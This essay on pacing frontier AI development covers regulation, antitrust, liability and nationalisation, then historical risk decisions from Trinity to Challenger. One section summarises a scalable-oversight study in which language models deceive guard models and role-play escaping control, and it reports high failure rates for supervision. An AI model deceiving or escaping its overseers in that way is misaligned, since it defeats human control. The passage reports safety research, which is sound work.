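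3. Every frontier developer would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.
4. Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor, and an agency could extend the wait.
5. An agency such as CAISI would set capability thresholds that developers could not cross without matching improvements in safety.

The second principle would be the biggest change, because an American authority could act where companies now accept risk alone. Under the fifth, companies would no longer set the criterion for acceptable risk, but Amodei proposes no values for the thresholds. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas.

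Mowshowitz supports requiring risk assessments but doubts that anyone could write the requirement to stop an unwilling company from satisfying it with a worthless document. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects more broadly to Amodei's earlier plan. He thinks Amodei is sincere but is proposing rules that suit Anthropic, which already follows many of them. He argues that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. The November principles partly address his objection by giving regulators power over Anthropic too, but they don't remove the suspicion that a leading company will favour rules it can easily comply with.

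Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further. In September they introduced a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI. Casar responded to Amodei's essay by saying that slowing down is not enough and that AI too powerful for people to control should be illegal, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

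A ban would avoid the need to estimate a system's small residual risk, because the system would not be built. It would need a definition that inspectors could apply before such a system existed, and it would bind only American developers unless other countries joined. Amodei's rules have a similar limit, but they would delay American developers for less time, giving foreign rivals less time to catch up. Congress has not chosen between them. In September, Garekar judged that it was too divided to pass major safety legislation, at least before a serious incident.

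### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

Without a law requiring them to slow down, AI companies could agree among themselves to do so, but the agreement might violate antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If three competitors agree to postpone their next models by six months, their customers have to wait six months longer for better products. Prosecutors could bring charges, and customers could sue for three times their losses.

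Safety is a weak defence in antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price for contracts, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, holding that competitors cannot justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Companies that agreed to pause AI development because racing was dangerous would be making a very similar claim.

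Courts have good reason to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay the introduction of pollution-control equipment, using a joint research programme as cover. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt. AI companies could likewise describe an agreement as a safety measure when its main effect is to save them money or keep out a new competitor.

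Companies can probably share warnings about attacks and develop common tests without much antitrust risk, as long as each decides for itself when to release. A shared limit on training, such as the one Pachocki proposed, is riskier because it directly restricts what the companies produce. The ways to reduce that risk all depend on the government wanting a slowdown. Congress could exempt such an agreement, or a regulator with the necessary authority could impose the limit itself. The Defense Production Act also gives companies an antitrust defence for some voluntary agreements that the government sponsors, and officials used it to coordinate medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic.

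### Liability as a price paid afterwards

A government that sets no risk limit in advance can still try to hold companies liable for harm. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. The state must now persuade a court that OpenAI's precautions fell short, though it did not have to define an acceptable risk before the test.

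In theory, the prospect of such a suit puts a price on residual risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that skipping a month of testing would earn a company $50 million but raise the chance of a $10 billion accident by one percentage point. The added expected harm is $100 million, so a company that always paid for its accidents would do the tests. If victims could prove fault only 30% of the time, the company's expected bill would fall to $30 million, and skipping the tests would be profitable. Such a low rate is realistic because AI harms may be hard to trace to one model.

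Courts can give less weight to rivals' conduct than a competitor clause does. In a 1932 American case, two tugboats lost the barges they were towing in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs had radios at the time, but the appeals court still held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. If a court applied the same reasoning to AI, a developer couldn't excuse a missing safeguard by showing that its competitors lacked it too.

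Amodei wants to keep this kind of liability alongside regulation, and he doesn't want compliance with a safety law to protect a company from lawsuits. That seems right, because a regulator can act before anyone suffers harm but may choose the wrong rule. A court can later examine what went wrong, although it cannot undo the harm. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over internal records that no outside evaluator has seen.

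### One government project

A government could also end the race between its companies by combining them. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. A single American project would have no domestic rival, so its managers could delay a training run without another American developer overtaking them. National security agencies could help it protect model weights, and RAND thought the highest level of security would probably require such help. Its staff could share safety research without worrying about trade secrets or antitrust law.

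The safety benefit depends on what China does. A lone project that counted everyone's losses would have the same reason to wait as companies under Gan's common rule with no time limit. If it faced an equally strong Chinese project, its situation would be closer to Gan's race between two companies, which was far more dangerous. The Commission recommended its programme as a way to win a race, so the project's managers would probably be under pressure to hurry. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a rival might sabotage such a project.

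Nationalisation would also change who accepts the risk. The state would set the limit on risk, build the system and decide whether its own safeguards were adequate, with no separate regulator unless Congress created one. Secrecy could keep out reviewers such as METR, and employees who now take their concerns to the press might face prosecution. If the project succeeded, a few officials would control a technology that could give them power over everyone else, and better alignment would not reduce that danger.

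A government could get some of the benefits without taking over the companies. It could help secure their computing clusters, test their models, and set one risk limit for all of them. The companies would still compete for customers, but none could gain an advantage at home by accepting more risk than the limit allowed. Foreign developers would remain outside the limit, as they would with a single project, but inspectors would not be judging their own government's work.

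## Risk decisions in the atomic bomb and Moon programmes

The Manhattan Project, on which the Commission modelled its proposal, was the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb before Germany did. Early on, its physicists had to consider whether the bomb could destroy all life on Earth. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union raced each other to the Moon, and in 1967 each lost a crew in a spacecraft that its own engineers had worried about. People now cite the bomb test as a case of risking the planet to beat a rival. The Moon race seems a more hopeful example, because the Americans stopped for safety and still won.

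### Whether a bomb could set fire to the air

A fission bomb releases energy by splitting heavy atomic nuclei. Light nuclei can release energy by fusing, as hydrogen does in the Sun, but they repel each other and fuse readily only at extremely high temperatures. At a meeting in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether a fission bomb could heat the air enough for its nitrogen to fuse. The heat from that fusion might then start fusion in the next layer of air, and so on around the planet.

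J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later ran the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took a train to consult Arthur Compton, head of the project's Chicago laboratory. The two men discussed the problem at Compton's holiday home in Michigan and decided that they needed more experiments (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). Meanwhile Hans Bethe, who became head of the theorists at Los Alamos, did a first calculation. He recalled in a 1991 interview that he had found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely" and that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed (Horgan, 2023, *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*).

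The fullest version of the argument is a report numbered LA-602, which Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in August 1946. A fusion fire can spread only if the air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it. Very hot air loses energy mainly because its electrons give off X-rays when nuclei deflect them, and the X-rays escape through the surrounding air. The report therefore compares two rates:

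safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy gain from fusion

If the factor is above 1, the reaction dies out. Nobody had measured how easily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists deliberately overestimated the danger. They assumed that every sufficiently energetic collision led to fusion, and that every fusion released as much energy as the most productive likely reaction. Even then, the factor's lowest value was about 1.6, at around 100 billion degrees.

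Their other main argument was that no bomb could heat enough air to that temperature. The particles released by fusion travel about 57 metres before giving up their energy, so a smaller fireball would lose them and cool. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment for Pacing the Frontier*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, calculates that the first bomb fell short of heating a fireball of this size by a factor of about 100 million.

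The second margin is much more reassuring than the first. If fusion had been twice as fast as the physicists assumed, the first safety factor would have dropped from 1.6 to 0.8, and air at 100 billion degrees could have kept burning. The same mistake would hardly have affected the second margin of 100 million. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in a comment that Horgan published, says the physicists themselves found 1.6 a little low given the uncertainties.

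LA-602 showed that it was unreasonable to expect nitrogen fusion to spread through the atmosphere. It gave no probability and left open a "distant possibility" that the air could burn in some less simple way. It called for further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. The report was finished 13 months after the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of 16 July 1945. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, but it remains unpublished. LA-602 is therefore better evidence about the physics than about what the people at Trinity knew.

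Teller wrote in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the physicists were then extrapolating further from known facts. He was arguing that a hydrogen bomb would be safe, so he had a reason to make the earlier uncertainty look larger.

Much of the experimental support for LA-602's conclusion came later. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator that could measure nitrogen fusion, and the results showed that fusion was less likely than LA-602 had assumed. Wiescher and Langanke report that, for security reasons, the experimenters did not know what the data were for. In 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, Teller had another group redo the analysis from first principles, and the group reached essentially the same conclusion.

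*LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975) describes a computer simulation by the Livermore weapons laboratory of a 375-megaton explosion in the air, thousands of times larger than Trinity. The simulation assumed that fusion was much easier than measurements allowed, but the reactions still stopped after adding less than 2.5% to the energy of the explosion. Later work at Livermore found that the ocean would burn only if it contained 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and someone set off a 20-million-megaton bomb. The physicists had been right about the air, although they had relied on their conclusion before anyone had measured the reaction.

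### Compton's three in a million

Compton's limit comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had talked to him. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that, in Buck's account, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, so the work continued.

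If this account is accurate, it is a rare case of people setting a numerical limit on the risk of human extinction. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone comes to about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting people who would have been born later. The limit would also have applied whatever Germany did. Buck quotes Compton as saying it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. AI companies' competitor clauses, by contrast, make their safety limits depend on what competitors do.

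But there are good reasons to doubt that anyone used such a limit. Buck was reporting a conversation about events 17 years earlier. Compton wrote in his 1956 memoir that going ahead required a firm and reliable conclusion that the bombs could not explode the air or the sea, and he gave no number. It is also hard to see how anyone could have calculated a chance of slightly less than three in a million without measurements of nitrogen fusion. In *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Horgan reports that Bethe said Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. In 1976 Bethe wrote that ignition was not a matter of probabilities, because it was impossible.

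Bethe had been more cautious just after the war. Time quoted him telling a Senate committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely", and Bethe (1946) wrote that the public's concern was "very well taken" and needed detailed study. Wellerstein suspects that by the time of the interview Bethe was tired of the subject and played down how much doubt there had been. Teller gave Buck's figure a little support in an oral history for Web of Stories, where he recalled that later research had strengthened the physicists' assurance, from a chance of "one in a million" to no chance at all. It seems most likely that somebody used such a phrase to mean "practically impossible", and that Buck or Compton later remembered it as a limit.

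The figure has also changed in the retelling. Horgan gives it as one in three million, about a ninth of Buck's number, and a recent AI paper gives it as three in 100,000, ten times Buck's number. The highest of the three figures reported for the same man's limit is 90 times the lowest.

It is also unclear who accepted the risk. Daniel Ellsberg, who wrote a history of American nuclear planning, found no evidence that the scientists had told the country's civilian leaders about it, which suggests that the physicists settled a question about everyone's survival among themselves. Hitler apparently heard of a similar worry. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, remembered that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise that a chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted". Inside Science attributes Germany's decision not to pursue a bomb mainly to logistics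 rather than to this worry.

Before the underwater bomb test of 1946, the Nobel-winning physicist Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe that an argument for running even the slightest risk of the sea exploding looked "exceedingly weak" to an outsider. Bridgman did not really expect an explosion, but he feared that the public would turn against science if it learned that physicists had made such a decision on flimsy evidence.

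### The Compton constant

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) gives the figure of three in 100,000 and defines the "Compton constant" as the probability that humans lose control of superintelligent AI. The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-author, wants every company trying to build such AI to calculate this probability. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* quotes his complaint that it's not enough to say "we feel good about it". The news report *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* adds that Tegmark's own calculation gave a 90% probability that highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat.

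Engels and colleagues studied whether a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one by having language models play four games, with one model as the guard and another trying to defeat it. The guard had to identify a liar in the party game Mafia, judge a debate, spot a hidden flaw in a computer program, or stop an AI from escaping in a role-played wargame. From the results they estimated how well people could supervise a much stronger model through a chain of guards, each watching one slightly stronger than itself. They assumed a total gap of 400 Elo points, an advantage that would be expected to win a chess player about ten games in eleven.

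| Game | Estimated chance that supervision succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | 9.4% |

A judge who chose sides at random in the debate game would be right half the time, so the result for debate is less encouraging than it looks. In the other three games, supervision fails in roughly nine cases out of ten, which is close to Tegmark's figure. But Engels and colleagues describe their games as simplified. The models were following instructions to deceive, and the escape took place in a story, which is very different from escaping from a real company's computers. The games measure how supervision changes as models improve, and the paper leaves a realistic estimate of the Compton constant to future work.

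The Trinity physicists knew how hot air loses energy, so they could overstate every uncertain quantity and still show that the reaction would die out. The comparison with AI is weak here because AI researchers have no comparable law that limits what a superintelligent system could do. A 90% failure rate in a game is therefore not a worst-case estimate of the same kind, and would not be one even if the rate were 1%.

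The name "constant" is also misleading, because the chance of losing control depends on what developers do. The risk may recur with each new system, as Engels and colleagues acknowledge. If each round of supervision carried a 1% chance of permanent failure, control would more likely than not be lost within 69 rounds, which is less than six years if a new generation of AI arrived every month. Keeping the total risk low would therefore require a much stricter limit on the risk from each system.

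Tegmark's practical demand is still reasonable, even though the history casts doubt on Engels and colleagues' claim that Compton supported the test because of his estimate. The physicists took a far-fetched danger seriously, chose assumptions that made it look worse, and looked for more than one reason why it could not happen. An AI company could do the same and publish its argument before training a system, even if it could not justify a numerical estimate of the risk.

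### The race with Germany

Fear of a German bomb helped start the American project. The US Department of Energy's history of the project describes a 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany was probably supporting uranium research. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, the same fear convinced Compton and Oppenheimer in 1942 that they had to press ahead while others calculated whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

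By that year, Germany had mostly given up on building a bomb. The Americans, who were then expanding their own programme, had no reliable way of knowing this. British intelligence concluded early in 1944 that Germany was doing no large-scale work on a bomb. The Americans were not convinced until November, when a mission following the Allied armies found a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg. The papers showed that Germany was years behind.

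Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, left the project at the end of 1944. In a 1985 essay, he wrote that he had joined only because he thought the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one, and that he asked to leave when he learned that Germany had abandoned its effort. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist to leave on grounds of conscience, and almost everyone else stayed. According to his essay, some of the colleagues he spoke to wanted to see whether the bomb would work before they discussed how to use it. Others hoped that it would save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. He was recalling these motives four decades later.

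Germany surrendered in May 1945, but the project had a new deadline by the time of the Trinity test ten weeks later. President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam, and Oppenheimer later testified that the laboratory had been under great pressure to test the bomb before the meeting. The test took place the day before the conference opened.

In the earlier test for a single delay, the chance that Germany would finish first was close to zero from 1942, although nobody in America could have known that then. Racing was a reasonable response to poor information for at least the first two years. The last seven months are harder to justify as a race, and they suggest that a project can continue after the rivalry that prompted it has ended. But the United States was still at war with Japan, so the scientists who stayed had another reason to continue.

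In a comment on "Pacing the Frontier", the employees' letter of July 2026, OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao wrote that the Manhattan Project had thought it might ignite the atmosphere and tested the bomb anyway. Zhao feared that competition with China would lead people to take similarly excessive risks with AI. A LessWrong post about this comment objects that the physicists had effectively ruled ignition out before the test. That is broadly right, although the 1946 report that the post treats as proof does not prove what they had established by 1945. Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on the end of the world before the Trinity test. James Conant, one of the project's leaders, briefly thought that the air had caught fire when he saw the size and duration of the flash.

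Zhao could have made a better case with the fallout from the Trinity test. Five days after the test, the project's chief medical officer, Stafford Warren, reported that radioactive dust had been a potentially very serious hazard across a strip almost 30 miles wide and 90 miles long. The project had teams measuring the radiation and plans for an evacuation, so its leaders knew of this danger. They accepted it on behalf of families living in the area, whom the army had not warned because the test was secret.

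### Castle Bravo

Nine years later, the same community of weapons designers seriously underestimated the yield of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb tested at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. It yielded 15 megatons instead of about 6. Its fuel contained two forms of lithium. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it splits the nucleus and produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses very easily. The designers counted on this reaction and expected lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium, to contribute almost nothing. But a fast enough neutron also splits lithium-7, producing tritium and releasing a neutron. The extra tritium led to more fusion, which released more fast neutrons, and these split more of the uranium around the fuel.

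The fallout reached more than 200 Marshall Islanders, 28 American servicemen and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation* quotes a member of Congress who said the explosion was so far beyond what anyone had expected that "you might say it was out of control". The larger yield was only part of the problem, because the commanders had also gone ahead after forecasters reported the night before that the winds were becoming less favourable. They fired the next bomb 26 days later, after greatly enlarging the area that ships had to avoid. That bomb also far exceeded its original predicted yield, for the same reason.

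Bravo is good evidence that excellent physicists can leave out something important, which is the kind of error that Ord and colleagues warn about. But it doesn't show that the calculation about the atmosphere was equally unreliable, because the physicists in LA-602 assumed that an unmeasured reaction happened as often as possible, while Bravo's designers assumed that a poorly understood reaction hardly happened at all. Bravo's yield was 2.5 times the prediction. An error of that size in the wrong direction would have eliminated the safety factor of 1.6 but made almost no difference to the margin of 100 million.

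An AI developer can check its own argument the same way, by asking whether the conclusion would still hold if an important input were wrong by a factor of two or three.

### Apollo 1

In early 1967, the United States was trying to meet President Kennedy's goal of landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. On 27 January, three astronauts, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee, climbed into an Apollo spacecraft on the launch pad to rehearse for their flight, which was due on 21 February. A fire broke out in the cabin and killed all three.

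American spacecraft used pure oxygen because it needed lighter and simpler equipment than a mixture of gases. In space the cabin pressure was about a third of that at sea level, so the crew breathed a safe amount of oxygen and a fire would burn less fiercely. But for the rehearsal, technicians raised the pressure slightly above the outside air pressure to check the cabin for leaks. The cabin then held more than five times as much oxygen as the same volume of ordinary air. Materials that burn slowly in air burn very fast in those conditions, and the cabin contained a lot of nylon netting, foam and Velcro.

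The main hatch opened inwards and took at least 90 seconds to remove. The fire raised the pressure inside, which held the hatch shut. The cabin burst about 15 seconds after the crew first reported fire. NASA had not classified the rehearsal as hazardous because the rocket contained no fuel, so no fire crew was standing by.

In 1966 an executive at General Electric wrote to Joseph Shea, who managed the spacecraft programme at NASA, to warn him about the danger of fire in pure oxygen. Shea thought there was enough margin to keep a fire from starting but admitted that they would have problems if one did. The crew had complained about the amount of flammable material in the cabin, and Shea had ordered its removal but had not made sure that it happened. Fires in oxygen-rich test chambers had already injured or killed people in the United States. A similar fire killed a Soviet trainee cosmonaut,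 Valentin Bondarenko, in 1961, but the Soviet Union kept his death secret until the 1980s. If it had published what happened, the Americans might have taken the danger more seriously.

It is hard to say how much the schedule contributed to the Apollo 1 fire. The spacecraft arrived at the launch site with 113 significant engineering changes unfinished, and engineers later ordered hundreds more, which suggests haste. But NASA had chosen pure oxygen years earlier, to save weight and complexity, and had flown 16 crews in it without a fire. That success probably did as much as the deadline to make the rehearsal seem routine. The review board never identified the exact source of the spark. It blamed the combination of pressurised oxygen, flammable materials, vulnerable wiring and poor means of escape, and found that people absorbed in the difficulties of space travel had neglected more ordinary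 questions of safety.

### Soyuz 1

The Soviet Union launched its new spacecraft, Soyuz 1, less than three months later, on 23 April 1967. Its pilot, Vladimir Komarov, was supposed to dock with a second Soyuz carrying three more cosmonauts. One of the solar panels did not open, which left the spacecraft short of power, and controllers cancelled the second launch. Komarov brought the damaged craft out of orbit manually, but the main parachute stuck in its container. The reserve parachute then tangled, and he died when the capsule hit the ground.

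Soyuz's known defects were more obvious than Apollo's. The Soviet Union had attempted three uncrewed test flights, and all three had gone badly. The first spacecraft ran out of fuel for controlling its orientation, and its self-destruct system blew it up. On the second attempt, the escape rocket fired on the launch pad and started a fatal fire. The third spacecraft returned with a hole burned through its heat shield and sank through the ice of the Aral Sea. A cautious programme would have flown at least one successful test before carrying a crew.

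Soviet leaders had political reasons to hurry. They wanted a success in the year of the revolution's 50th anniversary, preferably around May Day. No cosmonaut had flown for two years, while the United States had flown ten Gemini crews. Nikolai Kamanin, who was in charge of the cosmonauts, recorded doubts about the spacecraft in his diary, but the chief designer, Vasily Mishin, and other officials approved the flight. Historians still disagree about how directly the Kremlin imposed the date and about how far the engineers had persuaded themselves that they had fixed the faults.

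Several well-known stories about the flight are much less certain. The story that engineers listed 203 defects in a memo, which Yuri Gagarin, the first man in space, tried to get to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, rests largely on what a former KGB officer recalled decades later. In the same account, Komarov expected to die but refused to withdraw because Gagarin, his backup, would have had to take his place. An American intelligence analyst claimed that listeners had heard Komarov cursing the people who sent him up, but the historian Asif Siddiqi points to transcripts in which he sounds calm. The cause of the parachute failure is also disputed. The official inquiry concluded that air pressure had squeezed the parachute container, while some engineers later blamed a sticky coating left inside it during manufacture. Whether or not these stories are true, the launch was reckless because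 it went ahead after three failed tests.

### What happened when both sides stopped

Both countries then stopped flying people for well over a year:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Time from disaster to next crewed flight | About 20 months, to October 1968 | 18 months, to October 1968 |
| Main changes | A hatch that opened outwards in seconds, fewer flammable materials, protected wiring, and a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen on the launch pad | A larger, smoother parachute container and more flights without a crew |
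| Work during the stop | First flights of the Saturn V Moon rocket and the lunar lander, without crews | Automatic docking of uncrewed spacecraft |

The Americans landed on the Moon in July 1969, five months before Kennedy's deadline. Apollo is therefore a counterexample to the claim that stopping for safety means losing the race. NASA made a deadly spacecraft much safer, and the delay gave the builders of the lunar lander, which was behind schedule, more time. George Low, who replaced Shea, also introduced stricter control over changes to the spacecraft, so the pause improved the programme's decision-making as well as its hardware.

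But the precedent is less helpful to an AI company considering a pause alone. The Soviet Union stopped three months after the United States did, for its own reasons, and the two sides resumed within 15 days of each other. The Soviet Moon rocket was also well behind the Saturn V, and it failed on all four test flights between 1969 and 1972. NASA was partly lucky, because it could not have known in January 1967 that its rival would stop too. A leading AI company that stopped for 20 months could not count on its rivals also stopping or being so far behind.

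The pause also applied only to flights with astronauts. NASA kept developing everything else, much as Anthropic postponed a training run in November 2026 while its research continued. That made sense for Apollo because the danger was to the people on board, and flying rockets without them removed it. With AI, continuing the research may itself bring the danger closer.

### Sending Apollo 8 to the Moon

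In August 1968, before any Apollo crew had flown, George Low proposed sending the second crew around the Moon. NASA had originally planned to test the lunar lander in Earth orbit, but the lander was late. By flying without it, NASA could practise navigation and communication near the Moon instead of waiting months.

NASA changed the plan for Apollo 8 partly because American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to attempt a crewed flight around the Moon, perhaps within months. In September, the Soviet Zond 5 spacecraft carried tortoises around the Moon and brought them back alive. Frank Borman, who commanded Apollo 8, later said that when he was told of the change, he was also warned that the Soviets might go first. Low gave more weight to delays to the lunar lander and the end-of-decade deadline when he explained the decision. NASA already had technical reasons to want the flight, and Soviet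 competition probably made it seem more urgent.

Apollo 8 carried considerable risk. The Saturn V had flown only twice, and on its second flight, in April 1968, it shook violently, two engines shut down early and another failed to restart in orbit. Once Apollo 8 was circling the Moon, a single engine had to work to bring the crew home. The crew also had no lunar lander to shelter in if their spacecraft failed. When an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 on the way to the Moon in 1970, its crew survived by moving into their lander. The same accident would have killed the Apollo 8 crew. William Anders, a member of that crew, later said he had put the chance of not coming back at about one in three.

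NASA made extensive checks before it accepted this risk. Engineers traced the engine failures to fuel lines that broke from vibration in a vacuum. The lines had survived ground tests because ice formed on them in ordinary air and damped the vibration. Engineers redesigned the lines, found a way to reduce the rocket's shaking, and tested both repairs on the ground, but not on another uncrewed flight. NASA also made the mission depend on the success of Apollo 7, which spent 11 days in Earth orbit in October and fired the crucial engine eight times without a failure. NASA gave final approval only in November.

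The flight plan allowed for more decisions along the way. The crew first circled the Earth while controllers checked the spacecraft. They then left on a path that would swing them around the Moon and back even if the main engine failed, and they tested the engine briefly on the way out. They gave up that free return only when they entered lunar orbit on 24 December. Deciding in stages is a much better way to accept a large risk than deciding once on launch day, and AI developers can copy part of this approach by widening access to a model gradually.

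The Soviets were more careful than the Americans feared. Soviet officials wanted successful flights without a crew before they sent cosmonauts around the Moon. In November Zond 6 lost cabin pressure and crashed on landing, and they did not send a crew in December. Their caution lost them the chance to be the first to send people around the Moon. A Soviet success would have hurt only American prestige, since it would not have put anyone on Earth in danger.

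## Challenger, the Boeing 737 MAX and the limits of comparison with AI

By the 1980s, NASA approved each flight through a formal review with four levels of management. Contractors certified their hardware in writing, managers questioned them, and those managers then defended their conclusions to their superiors. NASA followed this process before launching the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died. An outside regulator spent about five years certifying Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, and two of the planes later crashed within five months of each other. These accidents are harder to explain than the crash of Soyuz 1, which flew after three failed tests, because NASA and Boeing had long experience and careful procedures.

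### A seal that was not supposed to burn

Two solid-fuel boosters lifted the shuttle off the ground. Each was a steel tube that technicians assembled from segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup, and putty in front of them was meant to keep hot gas away. Morton Thiokol, the contractor, expected the pressure at ignition to close the joint more tightly.

In a 1977 test, pressure bent the shuttle's booster joint open instead of closing it. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center objected almost immediately. Leon Ray, one of the engineers, called leaving the design alone "unacceptable". Two later memos to his superior apparently received no reply. NASA fitted larger sealing rings but kept the basic design. In 1982 Marshall accepted that the backup ring might not work once the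 joint had opened, so a single failed ring could destroy the shuttle. The design therefore broke NASA's rule that such parts needed a backup. Senior managers waived the rule in March 1983, a week before the next flight.

Hot gas had first burned a ring on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. In early 1984 NASA doubled the air pressure it used to check the joints for leaks. The stronger test was meant to make the boosters safer, but it probably made the problem worse by blowing holes in the putty, which let hot gas reach the rings. One of the first nine flights had damage in the joints between segments, but more than half of the later ones did.

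Thiokol and NASA kept finding reasons why the damage was acceptable. They calculated that gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a laboratory test showed that a ring could still seal with 0.095 inches missing. In April 1985, a ring in one of the nozzle joints lost 0.171 inches, more than twice the maximum in a more recent calculation. Marshall placed a formal constraint on further launches, but its booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, waived it for six flights in a row.

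In December Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system, although nobody had solved it. When investigators asked the engineer Brian Russell why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Staff marked the problem closed on 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger flew. Mulloy later called that entry a mistake. The constraint therefore never came up in Challenger's reviews.

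### Proving that it was unsafe to fly

The forecast for launch morning was 26°F (−3°C). The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and hot gas had blown a lot of black soot past them. Thiokol's engineers feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal the joint in time. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, compared it to pushing a brick rather than a sponge into a crack.

On the evening before the launch, Thiokol and NASA discussed the problem by telephone from Utah, Alabama and Florida. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended waiting until the rings were at 53°F or warmer. George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" by this advice, but he would not launch against it. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight, and that the rule might force NASA to wait until April. NASA's managers also objected,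 reasonably, that gas had blown past a ring on a flight at 75°F, so cold could not be the whole explanation. Boisjoly replied that the damage had been much worse in the cold, but admitted he could not quantify the danger.

Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice president then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers decided in favour of the launch. Lund later testified that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that night he and his colleagues had slipped into trying to prove that the booster would fail. He said they "couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work."

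Nobody could have proved before the launch that Challenger's booster joints would fail, because the joints damaged on earlier flights had all held. If a company delays only when its engineers can prove that a disaster will happen, it will almost never delay for a danger it does not understand.

Mulloy and his manager telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the head of the shuttle programme, late that night. According to the Presidential Commission, they discussed rough seas that might prevent ships from recovering the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. Aldrich and three other senior officials, including the launch director, testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director was sure NASA would have waited if he had known.

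The engineers also had better evidence than they realised. People on the call had compared only the flights with damaged rings, which had taken place at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. The pattern appears once the undamaged flights are included:

| Temperature of the joints | Flights | Flights with damage to these rings |
|---|---|---|
| 66°F or warmer | 20 | 3 |
| 63°F or colder | 4 | 4 |

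If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 300. Challenger's joints were at about 31°F at launch.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Presidential Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates at NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle on any flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and management the lowest. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

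The historical record did not support the managers. Of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that careful builders might get the failure rate below 1 in 100 but probably could not reach 1 in 1,000, and the shuttle needed two such rockets. Managers answered that those rockets were uncrewed and that NASA relied on engineering judgement for crewed flights. Will Willoughby, NASA's former head of reliability, said that "Statistics don't count for anything," according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989).

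Feynman also objected to how officials used the term "safety factor". On one flight, gas burned a ring to a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in tests, and officials called this a safety factor of three. He compared the ring to a new bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load. The bridge is still standing, but it has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all.

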